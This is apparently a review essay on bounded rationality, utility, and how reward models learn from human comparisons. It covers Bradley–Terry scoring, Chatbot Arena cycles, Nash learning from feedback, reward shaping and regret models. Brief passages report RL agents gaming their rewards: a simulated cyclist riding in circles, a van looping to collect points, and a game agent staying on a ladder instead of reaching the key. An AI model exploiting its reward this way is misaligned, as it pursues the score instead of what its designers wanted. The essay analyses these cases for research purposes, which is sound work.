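*Tractable Choice* (2023) answers two objections. The first is that people are not computers. Camara replies that his theorem assumes only that people can't efficiently solve problems widely thought to be fundamentally hard. If someone could always make the best choices, others could use those choices to solve such problems. The second objection is that computer scientists judge a method by its worst case, while a person might do well in 99% of cases and guess in the rest. Camara agrees that this could be a perfectly reasonable way to choose, but says it violates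 the usual definition of rationality, which requires the best choice every time. His theorem therefore counts against exact maximization but leaves open how close people usually come to it.

*Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) classified 68–78% of participants, depending on the experiment, as narrow bracketers, who judge each decision separately, and only 6–13% as people who considered their decisions together. This fits Camara's theorem but doesn't confirm his explanation. He notes that an algorithm can store the best answer to any particular choice, so limited computation restricts only how choices vary across many possible sets of options. For the same reason, he argues, "maximizing utility subject to a time limit" has no clear meaning unless we know how a person searches. This is another problem for models that constrain thinking instead of subtracting utility for it.

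Camara's last theorem concerns a person whose objective is definite but too hard to maximize exactly. For many such objectives, no efficient method of choosing can both fit some expected-utility function and guarantee any fixed share of the best possible result. Some efficient methods do guarantee at least half of the best result, but their choices fit no utility function. A person with a utility function may therefore be better off making choices that look inconsistent. This makes inconsistent choices weaker evidence against a single scale. Consistent choices may maximize a simpler function than the person's own, so they are also weaker evidence of what the person wants. For example, an observer who saw the investor take two safe payments of 4 would not learn that the investor preferred 10 to 8.

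A mind too limited to find the best option might still have a complete ranking of all of them, partly because comparing two options is often much easier than finding the best of a billion. The investor's ranking fits in one short formula, the square root of the total, so nobody has to store the comparisons. A defender can also cite a 2011 result by Echenique, Golovin and Wierman, which Camara discusses. In their model of consumer choice, any finite record of purchases that fits some utility function also fits one that is easy to maximize.

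But no one knows a short formula for ranking law against music, and working out a ranking takes effort. Suppose comparing the two careers takes effort worth 1 unit of utility and would improve the eventual choice by 10 units. Someone with a 5% chance of ever facing that choice can expect to gain only 0.5 units, so they should leave the careers unranked. The calculation can't show that the person has no ranking, since it assigns a value to choosing well. They may still be disposed to reach one, as Gustafsson suggests. But if people save mental effort as much as resource-rational models claim, we should expect them to leave many comparisons unmade.

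### Deciding how long to decide

Working out how much to think also takes thought. In the earlier example, a quick look had a net value of 6, a full check 5.5 and no thought 5. If comparing these three methods lowers the net value by 2, a person who compares them and picks the quick look ends up with 4, less than the 5 they would have had without thinking at all. They could first consider whether the comparison is worthwhile, but that takes thought too, as does deciding whether to consider it, and so on without end.

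Economists have long recognized this problem. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) recounts that John Conlisk argued for bounded rationality in 1996 partly on the grounds that deliberation is scarce. Roy Radner later distinguished models that add a cost of thinking to ordinary optimization from those that depart from optimization more radically. Most resource-rational models belong to the first group, so they face the regress directly.

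Lieder and Griffiths answer that evolution and learning have already solved most of this problem, so a person can use a simple rule without first calculating whether to use it. They don't expect the rules to be perfect, because evolution and learning are limited too. They suggest that people also have simple rules for choosing which rule to use.

This stops the regress, but it makes people's wants harder to infer. A habit that suited the problems of someone's childhood, or of their distant ancestors, may serve that person badly now. An observer who assumes the habit is the best way to get what the person wants today will infer the wrong wants.

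In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths' article, Cvetomir Dimov argues that psychologists know too little about the mind's limits, because even simple behaviour involves most of the mind at once. As a result, many successful applications of the method hardly depend on those limits. He recommends modelling the whole mind, and also working backwards from observed behaviour to the limits that would make it optimal. Lieder and Griffiths welcome both suggestions. But working backwards requires a utility function to start from, and a researcher who uses behaviour to find the limits can't use the same behaviour to test whether people are resource-rational.

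Mandelbaum, Won, Gross and Firestone argue that some errors go in the wrong direction, so limited resources can't explain them. In one experiment, people lifted a 250-gram box by itself and then together with two 30-gram boxes, and reported that it felt heavier alone than all three did together. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people may estimate volume and density separately and multiply them, with each estimate pulled towards what they expect. This can produce the illusion, but they offered the explanation after the fact.

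Davis and Marcus accuse Lieder and Griffiths of listing cases that fit their theory without looking carefully for those that don't. Lieder and Griffiths answer that they were surveying a method, not trying to prove people rational, and that they included cases where people fell short. They concede that researchers may be more likely to publish the successes.

In *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, Colombo (2020) accepts resource-rational analysis as a method for studying the mind but not as a standard for how people ought to think. Lieder and Griffiths mainly present it as a method in their article. When they defend it as a standard, they appeal to expected utility theory, so the defence won't persuade anyone who doubts that rational people must rank everything. They also agree with commentators that the method needs a better theory of where the utility function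 comes from.

### Predicting people and knowing what they want

A model can predict behaviour well without recovering what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann's explanations all predict the same behaviour correctly, including those whose rewards are exact opposites. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes a similar point about training from human feedback, which can produce useful behaviour even though the data only partly determine the reward.

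Researchers seldom know what people would do in every situation, so they also use estimated utilities to predict how people will respond to new conditions. These predictions test the estimates, because a wrong reward function can fit past behaviour but fail when circumstances change (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The paper describes a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. Economists estimated drivers' preferences from their choices under the existing tax, then simulated a lower tax on cars and a higher one on petrol. They concluded that the change could raise more revenue, reduce carbon dioxide emissions and make most citizens better off.

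The conclusions about revenue and emissions depend only on what drivers would do, but the conclusion about their welfare also depends on why. Suppose buyers treat 1,000 dollars of future fuel costs like 500 dollars on the price of a car. They may care less about later expenses, or they may not have worked out how much fuel the car will use. Both explanations predict the same purchases at every price, but in the second case buyers lose money they would have wanted to keep. An experimenter could tell them the full fuel cost and see whether they choose differently. If they do, someone still has to judge that the informed choice, rather than the original one, shows what they want.

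## What human comparisons of AI answers show

Companies that train language models also have to infer what people want from choices that may be poorly informed. They fit a reward model, which gives each answer one score, to people's choices between pairs of answers. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but keeps the same Bradley–Terry formula.

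Textbooks make modest claims for these scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that people judge answers under time pressure and may reward confident wrong answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation that doesn't imply human values are literally scalar. This is a fair defence, and the comparisons can be used to check how good the approximation is.

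### A test for whether scores can fit

If people choose A over B with probability $p$, the log-odds of that choice are $\ell_{AB} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. They are 0 for an even split, 1 for 73% and 2 for 88%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference between the two scores, so they must cancel around any cycle of comparisons:

$$\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} + \ell_{CA} = (r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0.$$

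Xing proves the converse. If the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle, and chains of comparisons connect all the answers, some set of scores fits the log-odds exactly. One answer gets a score of 0, and every other answer's score is the sum of the log-odds along any chain leading to it from the first. All chains to the same answer give the same score because every cycle sums to zero.

Preferences that fail this test can't be represented by Bradley–Terry scores, but they may still fit on a single scale. Suppose people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Bradley–Terry scores fit only if people choose A over C 88% of the time. If they do so only 73% of the time, the log-odds sum to $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ instead of 0. The majorities still rank A first, B second and C third, and an ordinal utility function can represent that ranking.

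Passing the test also proves little about people's preferences. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that scores always fit if the winning and losing answers to each prompt come independently from separate sources. An answer's score is then the logarithm of how much more likely the winning source is to produce it than the losing source. For example, a developer could label all of a strong model's answers as winners and all of a weak model's answers as losers. The data would pass the test perfectly, but the scores would only reflect which model was more likely to have written each answer.

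### How the majority's favourite can lose

Xing gives an example in which the fitted scores contradict the majority. For some small positive number $\varepsilon$, the log-odds are $\varepsilon$ for A over B, $\varepsilon$ for A over C, and $5\varepsilon$ for B over C. Majorities therefore prefer A to both B and C, and prefer B to C. But the log-odds around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A sum to $\varepsilon + 5\varepsilon - \varepsilon = 5\varepsilon$ rather than zero, so no scores fit them exactly.

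Training still produces scores. Set C's score to 0 and suppose people compare each pair equally often. For small log-odds, fitting the Bradley–Terry model is then almost the same as minimizing

$$(r_A - r_B - \varepsilon)^2 + (r_A - \varepsilon)^2 + (r_B - 5\varepsilon)^2.$$

The minimum satisfies $2r_A - r_B = 2\varepsilon$ and $2r_B - r_A = 4\varepsilon$, which gives

$$r_A = \tfrac{8}{3}\varepsilon, \qquad r_B = \tfrac{10}{3}\varepsilon.$$

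B therefore outranks A, although a majority prefers A to each of the others.

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.4, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. A wins 60% of its comparisons on average, while B wins 64%. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes that the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by this average, a method that voting theorists call the Borda count. The model therefore ranks B above A, because B's frequent wins over C outweigh its narrow losses to A.

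Limited attention can produce these numbers, because Xing's model multiplies the true difference in value by attention. Suppose people have no default tendency, and the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. The log-odds in the example follow if attention is $\varepsilon$ for A and B, $\varepsilon/2$ for A and C, and $5\varepsilon$ for B and C. Attention might differ this way if B and C are alike except for an obvious mistake in C, while A takes a different approach whose advantages are hard to check. If people paid the same attention to every pair, only the scale of the scores would change, and A would come first.

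Inattentive raters can miss a serious flaw, such as the wrong dose in a fluent medical answer, so an even split in votes doesn't always mean that two answers are equally good. Even when the raters' level of attention is known, halving it roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to tell which answer is better.

Xing suggests recording how long people take to answer. In an earlier experiment, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their response times indicated the size of the difference, averaging 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest differences, while their choices revealed almost nothing about it. However, the difference was always visible on the screen. Someone who overlooks a wrong dose in an AI answer may decide quickly and feel sure, so response times might not reveal the error.

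### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. It gives each model a single Bradley–Terry score. Xing applied the cycle test to 57,477 comparisons between 64 models. After leaving out ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

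Xing split the log-odds into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic remainder. The remainder made up 4.2% of the total squared size, weighted by the number of votes. Some remainder would appear by chance even if the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right. To find out how much, Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from a fitted Bradley–Terry model. The remainder averaged 2.5% in the simulations and reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of them ($p = 0.008$).

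One score per model therefore fits these votes closely but not exactly. After correcting for chance, the best scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, compared with the 1 bit in a fair coin flip. The evidence against an exact fit is also weaker if each tie counts as half a win for both models ($p = 0.06$). The cyclic part was largest for coding prompts, which is what we would expect from limited attention if code is hard to check, but there were too few votes to be confident about this.

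A larger study, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models and found a pattern that limited attention doesn't explain well. Votes between closely related models were more lopsided than the models' scores implied. Limited attention predicts votes closer to even, because people should find such models hard to tell apart. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. A given difference in scores had 1.37 times its usual effect on the log-odds when the two models were versions of the same model, and 1.26 times when they were different sizes from the same generation.

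Bakshi and colleagues suggest that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ, so a small advantage stands out. Voters also called ties more often between related versions (44% of votes) than between unrelated models (35%). When comparing related versions, voters seem either to see no difference or to see it clearly.

This isn't evidence against a single scale, because Bakshi and colleagues' corrected model still gives each AI model one score. The correction changes only how strongly a difference in scores affects votes, which the Bradley–Terry formula assumes is the same for every pair. It also barely changes the leaderboard, where no model moves by more than three places. In an earlier set of Arena votes, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other model in the selection, even though the results as a whole violated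 stricter assumptions about order.

### Consistent voters, cyclic majorities

Even a strong cycle in pooled votes wouldn't show that any voter lacks a consistent ranking. Take three people who rank three answers:

| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Chloe | C | A | B |

Anna, Ben and Chloe each have a utility function. But Anna and Chloe prefer A to B, Anna and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Chloe prefer C to A. Each step of this cycle has a two-thirds majority, which gives log-odds of 0.69, so the log-odds around the cycle add up to 2.08 instead of zero. The same pattern appeared earlier in one person whose ranking changed from day to day.

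Pooled votes can fail the test even when the majorities are consistent. Suppose half the voters give A, B and C scores of 2, 0 and 0, while the other half give them 2, 2 and 0. Each half follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Together, they choose A over B 69% of the time, B over C 69% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. The first two figures each have log-odds of 0.8, so under a single Bradley–Terry model the third should have log-odds of 1.6, but it has log-odds of 2.

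Majority cycles become more likely as the number of answers grows. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves this for a model of varied individual preferences by dividing the answers into separate groups of three. If three voters rank three answers at random, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. With 300 answers, and so 100 groups, the chance that at least one group contains a cycle is more than 99%. Real voters' rankings agree far more than random ones, because some answers are plainly bad, so cycles should be rarer in practice.

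Chatbot Arena pools votes across different people, prompts and languages. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) grouped voters by the language of their prompts and found that, for some pairs of models, the groups disagreed about which was better. Xing acknowledges that pooling alone could produce the cyclic part of the votes. To find out whether individuals have cyclic preferences, researchers would need the same people to judge the same answers repeatedly, as Birnbaum's participants did with lotteries.

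Researchers also can't tell from pooled comparisons how opinions are distributed. Raheja and Pochhi report a proof that identifying the mix of preferences in a group requires rankings of at least three answers. If half the voters rank A above B above C and the other half rank them in the opposite order, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank B above A above C and the rest rank them in the opposite order. The two groups therefore produce identical pairwise votes, even though B is nobody's favourite in the first and A is nobody's favourite in the second.

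### What the scores recover when the model is wrong

When no scores fit people's choices exactly, training finds the scores whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this closeness is an average over pairs, weighted by how often people compared each pair. The weights can decide which answer scores higher, even when people's preferences stay the same. In Xing's example, if the developer has people compare A with B three times as often as the other pairs, A scores $\tfrac{2}{7}\varepsilon$ above B instead of $\tfrac{2}{3}\varepsilon$ below it.

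*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a similar reversal with two groups of answers. One group wins on balance when answers from the two are compared, but the other has the higher average fitted score.

Training can also go wrong when suitable scores exist. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, consider answers so similar that a neural network can give them only slightly different scores. If the network can separate two answers' scores by at most 0.01, its loss is 0.688 when it ranks them correctly and 0.693 when it scores them the same. It can therefore get close to its lowest possible loss without learning which answer is better. This problem would arise even if every judge had a utility function. Mohri and Zhong recommend training the network to keep scores a minimum distance apart, with a larger minimum for answers that differ more in meaning.

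### Fairness conditions for reward models

A reward model trained on many people's choices has to combine their preferences, much as an election does. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) studies two conditions from voting theory:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher score.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority preferences form a consistent ranking, the scores follow that ranking.

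Xing's example violates the majority condition. Violating it isn't necessarily a mistake, since voting theorists have long disagreed about whether narrow and overwhelming majorities should count equally. A reward model that contradicts a unanimous preference is much harder to defend.

Linear rewards, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its features, can do exactly that. Suppose the features are length and accuracy. All judges prefer accurate answers, but they care more about length: 60% like long answers and 40% like short ones. When one answer is 1 unit longer and equally accurate, 60% choose it. When another is 10 units longer and 1 unit more accurate, again 60% choose it. A 60% share has log-odds of about 0.4, so the weights must satisfy

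$$w_{\text{length}} = 0.4, \qquad 10\,w_{\text{length}} + w_{\text{accuracy}} = 0.4,$$

which gives accuracy a weight of −3.6. Now let the judges compare two answers of equal length, one of them a thousandth of a unit more accurate. They all choose the more accurate one, but such a small difference hardly affects the fit, and the reward model still gives it the lower score. Two positive weights would have agreed with the majority on all three pairs. The fit goes wrong because the Bradley–Terry model treats the same 60% share as the same difference in score, even though one answer was ten times as much longer.

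*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a theorem that linear rewards trained with any of a broad class of losses, including Bradley–Terry, can violate both conditions. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, add that replacing the weighted sum with a polynomial of limited degree doesn't solve the problem.

Nasipuri and colleagues also measured how often violations occur in real data, using groups of five people who each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. A linear Bradley–Terry reward reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. Their own method, which penalizes each reversal directly, reduced these figures to 0.4% and 1.7%. This method still gives each statement a single score, so many of the violations came from how the scores were fitted rather than from using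 a single score. But the researchers counted reversals among the same preferences they used for fitting, so the results don't show how either method would rank new statements. Companies also usually train a whole neural network, which is more flexible than a linear reward's weighted sum of fixed features.

Some violations can be avoided without giving up the Bradley–Terry model. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a proof that the majority condition holds if only one person judges each pair. In Xing's example, A would then have two wins, B one and C none, so the size of B's majority over C couldn't raise B above A. The same paper reports that suitably reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can enforce both conditions for linear rewards.

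### Learning preferences without scores

A general preference model compares two answers directly and predicts how likely people are to choose one over the other. It doesn't give either answer a score, so it can represent the cycle among Anna, Ben and Chloe. On data built to contain cycles, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) reports near-perfect accuracy for such a model and much lower accuracy for Bradley–Terry. This gap is expected because Bradley–Terry ranks the answers, and any ranking of three answers gets at least one step of a cycle wrong.

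When there are no scores to maximize, Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two language models, each trained to give the answer people would prefer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes how the developer first fits a preference model to human comparisons, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone. A language model at equilibrium wins at least half the time against any opponent. In practice, developers also penalize drifting too far from the original model.

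In Xing's example, the equilibrium without that penalty is to always answer A, because A beats both alternatives. The size of B's majority over C makes no difference. With Anna, Ben and Chloe, the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time. This random mixture ties with every answer, whereas any fixed answer would lose to some other answer two thirds of the time.

This is a reasonable compromise between people who disagree, but it is less clearly a model of what one person wants. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) defines the preference model's output as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers one answer to the other, so it describes a population. Whichever answer the mixture produces, two of the three voters would have preferred the same other answer. Xing adds that a preference model may accurately reproduce people's choices without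 showing what they would choose if they noticed everything relevant. For example, if most people miss the wrong dose, the equilibrium will include it.

The measured benefits are mixed. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* reports that a Nash-trained model won 59.8% of comparisons on a summarization task against the same model trained with ordinary human feedback methods. This is encouraging, but the training procedures also differed in other ways, so cycles may not be the reason.

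In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) tested a practical version called Direct Nash Optimization. It raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%, while direct preference optimization on a fixed set of comparisons raised it to 37.0%. Each result comes from a single training run, and GPT-4o served as teacher, opponent and judge.

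The gain can't have come from learning cyclic preferences, because the practical version builds preferences from numerical ratings, which can never produce a cycle. GPT-4o rates each answer to a prompt from 0 to 6, and the language model learns to prefer high-rated answers to low-rated ones. Tsai and colleagues describe the method as a form of direct preference optimization that repeatedly collects new answers from the model in training. In a separate set of runs, leaving out either GPT-4o's own answers or the comparisons carried over from earlier rounds lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points.

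Bakshi and colleagues found almost no advantage in dropping scores when predicting Arena votes. A general preference model reduced the prediction error on new votes by at most about 0.02% and did worse than Bradley–Terry on pairs of models that were not compared in the training data. This fits Xing's finding that the cyclic part is small. But Arena results average over thousands of prompts, so cycles among the answers to a single prompt could cancel out.

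Neither the Bradley–Terry model nor general preference models can represent preferential gaps. Arena voters can call a tie, and did in 31% of the comparisons in Xing's data, but a tie doesn't show whether the voter was indifferent or unable to decide. Developers could let people who compare AI answers say that they don't know how they rank the answers, as Nielsen and Rigotti let people do with gambles.

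## What the words reward and utility are taken to mean

AI developers use "reward" for the score they fit to people's comparisons between options. Neuroscientists use the word for a signal in the brain, psychologists for something that triggers that signal, such as juice, and programmers for points in a game. "Utility" can mean a place in a ranking, a person's welfare or a feeling. A number that is accurate under one of these meanings can be misleading under another.

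### Six meanings of "reward"

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that AI researchers slip between several meanings of "reward". The literature contains at least six:

- How desirable something is in itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the philosopher Timothy Schroeder, whose 2004 theory says that to want something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward in learning.
- A biological signal that drives learning. Butlin (2021), in *AI alignment and human reward*, separates this from desires and preferences, which are other ways in which people value things.
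- Evolutionary success. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, study which rewards serve it best.
- An aid to training, such as points for getting closer to a target. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, works out when such points are harmless.
- A mark of a goal reached. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, gives the example of a program that mastered the board game Go with a reward of 1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 at every other step.
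- An instruction from an AI designer. Mathewson argues that people decide what good behaviour looks like and then turn that judgement into numbers.

The instruction a designer gives a machine may not match what the designer wants. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls the designer's preferences over outcomes the "true reward" and the number that the machine maximizes the "proxy reward". The word "reward" on its own could mean either.

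Reward and evolutionary success can also differ. Singh and colleagues simulated an animal on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The animal gained a point of fitness, the measure of evolutionary success, for every step on which it wasn't hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty animal couldn't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions and let the animal learn from each over a lifetime of 75,000 steps.

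The best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. Every reward function that did better than the best hunger-only one included a penalty for thirst. The penalty had to be small, because animals with too strong an incentive to avoid thirst gained little fitness. Given unlimited experience, an animal could learn from a reward for eating that it also needs to drink, but the penalty for thirst helps it learn this faster.

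### Points for reaching the hall

Engineers speed up learning in a similar way, called reward shaping. Suppose a robot has to get from the bedroom through the hall to the kitchen, and the designer gives a reward of 10 for reaching the kitchen and 0 for reaching the hall. A robot that starts by moving at random gets no feedback until it happens to find the kitchen. The designer therefore changes the rewards to 6 for the hall and 4 for the kitchen, which keeps the total at 10. The 6 is there to give the robot earlier feedback, not because anyone values the hall.

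The method of Ng, Harada and Russell gives each room a number called a potential, written $\Phi$. Here the hall has a potential of 6, and the bedroom and kitchen have 0. The bonus for moving from room $s$ to room $s'$ is

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

| Move | Original reward | Bonus | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom to hall | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Hall to kitchen | 10 | −6 | 4 |
| Hall to bedroom | 0 | −6 | −6 |

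The bonuses add up to zero along any route from the bedroom to the kitchen. A run that ends in the hall must also lose the 6 points, so that stopping there is still worth nothing. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the bonus becomes $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$.

Without the penalty for going back, the robot would earn 6 points every time it re-entered the hall, and two visits would give it more points than reaching the kitchen. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a destination and it learned to ride in circles. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that bonuses based on a potential never change which behaviour is best, whereas any other kind of bonus can change it in some environments.

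Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives such bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with higher estimates of what each position is worth. The designer could therefore drop the 6 points and have the robot start with a higher estimate for the hall. That estimate would be a guess about the route to the kitchen, so the bonus it replaces is little evidence that anyone values being in the hall.

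Designers of complex systems rely heavily on rewards added to help the system learn. Mathewson recounts that OpenAI's system for the video game Dota learned about ten times more slowly when its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. Sony's racing program received rewards for progress around the track, but it learned to follow a fast opponent instead of risking a collision by overtaking. Its designers then added a reward for passing other cars. These rewards reflect what worked in training as much as what the designers wanted from a race.

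### What people judge when they compare behaviour

Researchers who learn rewards from human comparisons usually assume that people prefer the course of events with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge behaviour by how far it falls short of the best available. They call this shortfall "regret", a technical term that does not refer to the emotion.

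Suppose a delivery van is five moves from its destination and each move has a reward of −1. One clip shows the van making two moves towards the destination, and another shows it making two moves away. The total reward is −2 in both clips, so a model based on totals predicts that people will choose each equally often. But most people would presumably prefer the van that is getting closer.

Let $V$ be the highest total reward the van can still get from a given position. When moves have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

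$$V(\text{start}) - \big(\text{rewards in the clip} + V(\text{end})\big).$$

The van starts at $V = -5$. After two moves towards the destination, $V$ is −3, so the regret is $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$. After two moves away, $V$ is −7, so the regret is $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$. When outcomes depend on chance, Knox and colleagues measure the shortfall in expected results, so a bad decision to buy a lottery ticket still counts as bad if the ticket wins.

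The researchers tested the idea with a delivery game on a 100-square grid. Reaching the destination paid 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks brought small gains and losses. People recruited online practised the game and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing those who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

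Regret predicted the choices better than total reward did, with an average prediction error of 0.57 against 0.62, where pure guessing gives 0.69. These errors correspond roughly to giving people's actual choices probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50%, so both models left much unexplained. Rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few comparisons, though both models succeeded once there were a few hundred. The test favored the total reward model, because Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help it.

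Participants could also answer "can't tell", but Knox and colleagues left those answers out. Some of those answers may have reflected preferential gaps, but because the game had a known payoff in dollars, it's more likely that people were unsure which clip was better. As in the spider task, the researchers supplied the scale, so the choices can't show whether people's own preferences fit a scale.

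The way researchers ask for comparisons also affects what those comparisons express. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to judge by a chosen quantity, such as total reward or regret. Showing people the quantity or training them to use it brought their answers close to the preference model based on that quantity. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some cases. Training was less reliable when people had to apply it to a new task, perhaps because the training tired them.

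### When the learned number is not a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people judge by regret, a program that assumes they judge by total reward will learn an approximation of each move's "advantage" rather than its reward. The advantage is 0 for the best move available and negative for any other. In the van example, a move towards the destination has an advantage of 0 and a move away has −2.

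Using the exact advantages as rewards leaves the best routes unchanged, because the most the van can then earn is 0, which it gets by always making the best move. The advantages are the original rewards after shaping, with $V$ as the potential. They also make learning easier, because each move's immediate reward already reflects its long-term consequences.

Learned advantages are approximate, and comparisons between clips of equal length can't show whether every move's score is off by the same amount. If every score is 1.5 too high, a move towards the destination scores 1.5 and a move away scores −0.5. Each round trip back and forth then adds 1 point, so the van gets the highest total by never arriving. If the scores are too low, it may end the trip when it should keep going.

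In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared adding up the learned scores as rewards with taking the highest-scoring move at each step. The results differed in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the better method was the one they had predicted from whether the van could gain points by driving in a loop. Adding examples of what happens after the task ends, with a reward of 0, reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

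An agent playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge made a similar mistake with a reward learned from people. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) recounts that the agent had to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed there indefinitely. Being at the top is useful only if the agent goes on to get the key.

The distinction between reward and advantage also matters for language models. The usual training method picks the answer with the highest score and ignores the rest of the conversation. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because an answer can affect everything that follows, but it is correct if the score is an advantage, which already includes those effects. Knox and colleagues prefer to treat the score as an advantage, which leaves the training code unchanged. Their reading assumes that the people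 comparing answers think about how the conversation will continue, and we can't learn from the delivery game whether they do.

### Reward as notation

*The Syntax and Semantics of Goals*, by David Abel and Mark Ho, treats rewards as notation, like words in a language, and locates their meaning in preferences over ways of behaving. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. To connect rewards to preferences, someone has to specify how the rewards combine over time and how the resulting totals rank different policies.

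Two sets of rewards can then have the same meaning. Rewards of 0 at the hall and 10 at the kitchen, for example, rank the robot's possible policies in the same order as the shaped rewards. Abel and Ho's own example is a runner preparing for the Boston marathon who sets herself the goal of beating her previous day's time. She must also count getting slower as a loss, or her best plan is to alternate between slow and fast days and collect the reward for improvement repeatedly.

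This account clears up much of the confusion about designers' instructions. If two reward functions rank all behaviour the same way, it makes no sense to ask which one states the designer's real goal. But rewards with the same meaning can have different effects in training. For example, the robot that gets points for the hall may find the kitchen much sooner. Abel and Ho accept that some notations are easier to use than others. Someone trying to eat out less may plan better with the goal of cooking at home more, because choosing a dish is easier than listing restaurants to avoid.

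The account fits biological signals less well. A burst of dopamine, a chemical involved in learning, changes the brain whether or not it represents a ranking of behaviour.

### Four meanings of "utility"

Suppose a mother spends her savings on piano lessons for her son instead of a holiday for herself. Someone who says that the lessons had more utility for her could mean any of the following:

- She ranks the lessons above the holiday.
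- She is better off with the lessons.
- The lessons give her more pleasure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace this use to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789.
- Some quantity in her mind was higher for the lessons and caused her to choose them. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, training from human feedback assumes something like this when it treats comparisons as the product of underlying rewards.

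The statement about her ranking can be true even if the other three are false. For example, she may have kept a promise to her son without weighing anything, and then missed the holiday all year. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about rankings of options and lotteries, so it does not support the other three statements.

Economists have argued over whether utility also measures welfare in a way that we can compare between people, or only represents each person's ranking of options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite two 1953 papers on this question, by Robert Strotz and John Harsanyi. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a medicine and two patients who need it. If utilities only represent each patient's ranking, the doctor can't use them to tell who would gain more, because the unit of each scale is arbitrary.

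Harsanyi suggested imagining an equal chance of being any of the people affected. The doctor would then ask which use of the medicine is the better gamble for someone equally likely to be either patient. This gives the comparison a clear meaning, but the doctor still has to judge how good it would be to live each patient's life, and neither patient's ranking contains that information.

### From maximizing to wanting

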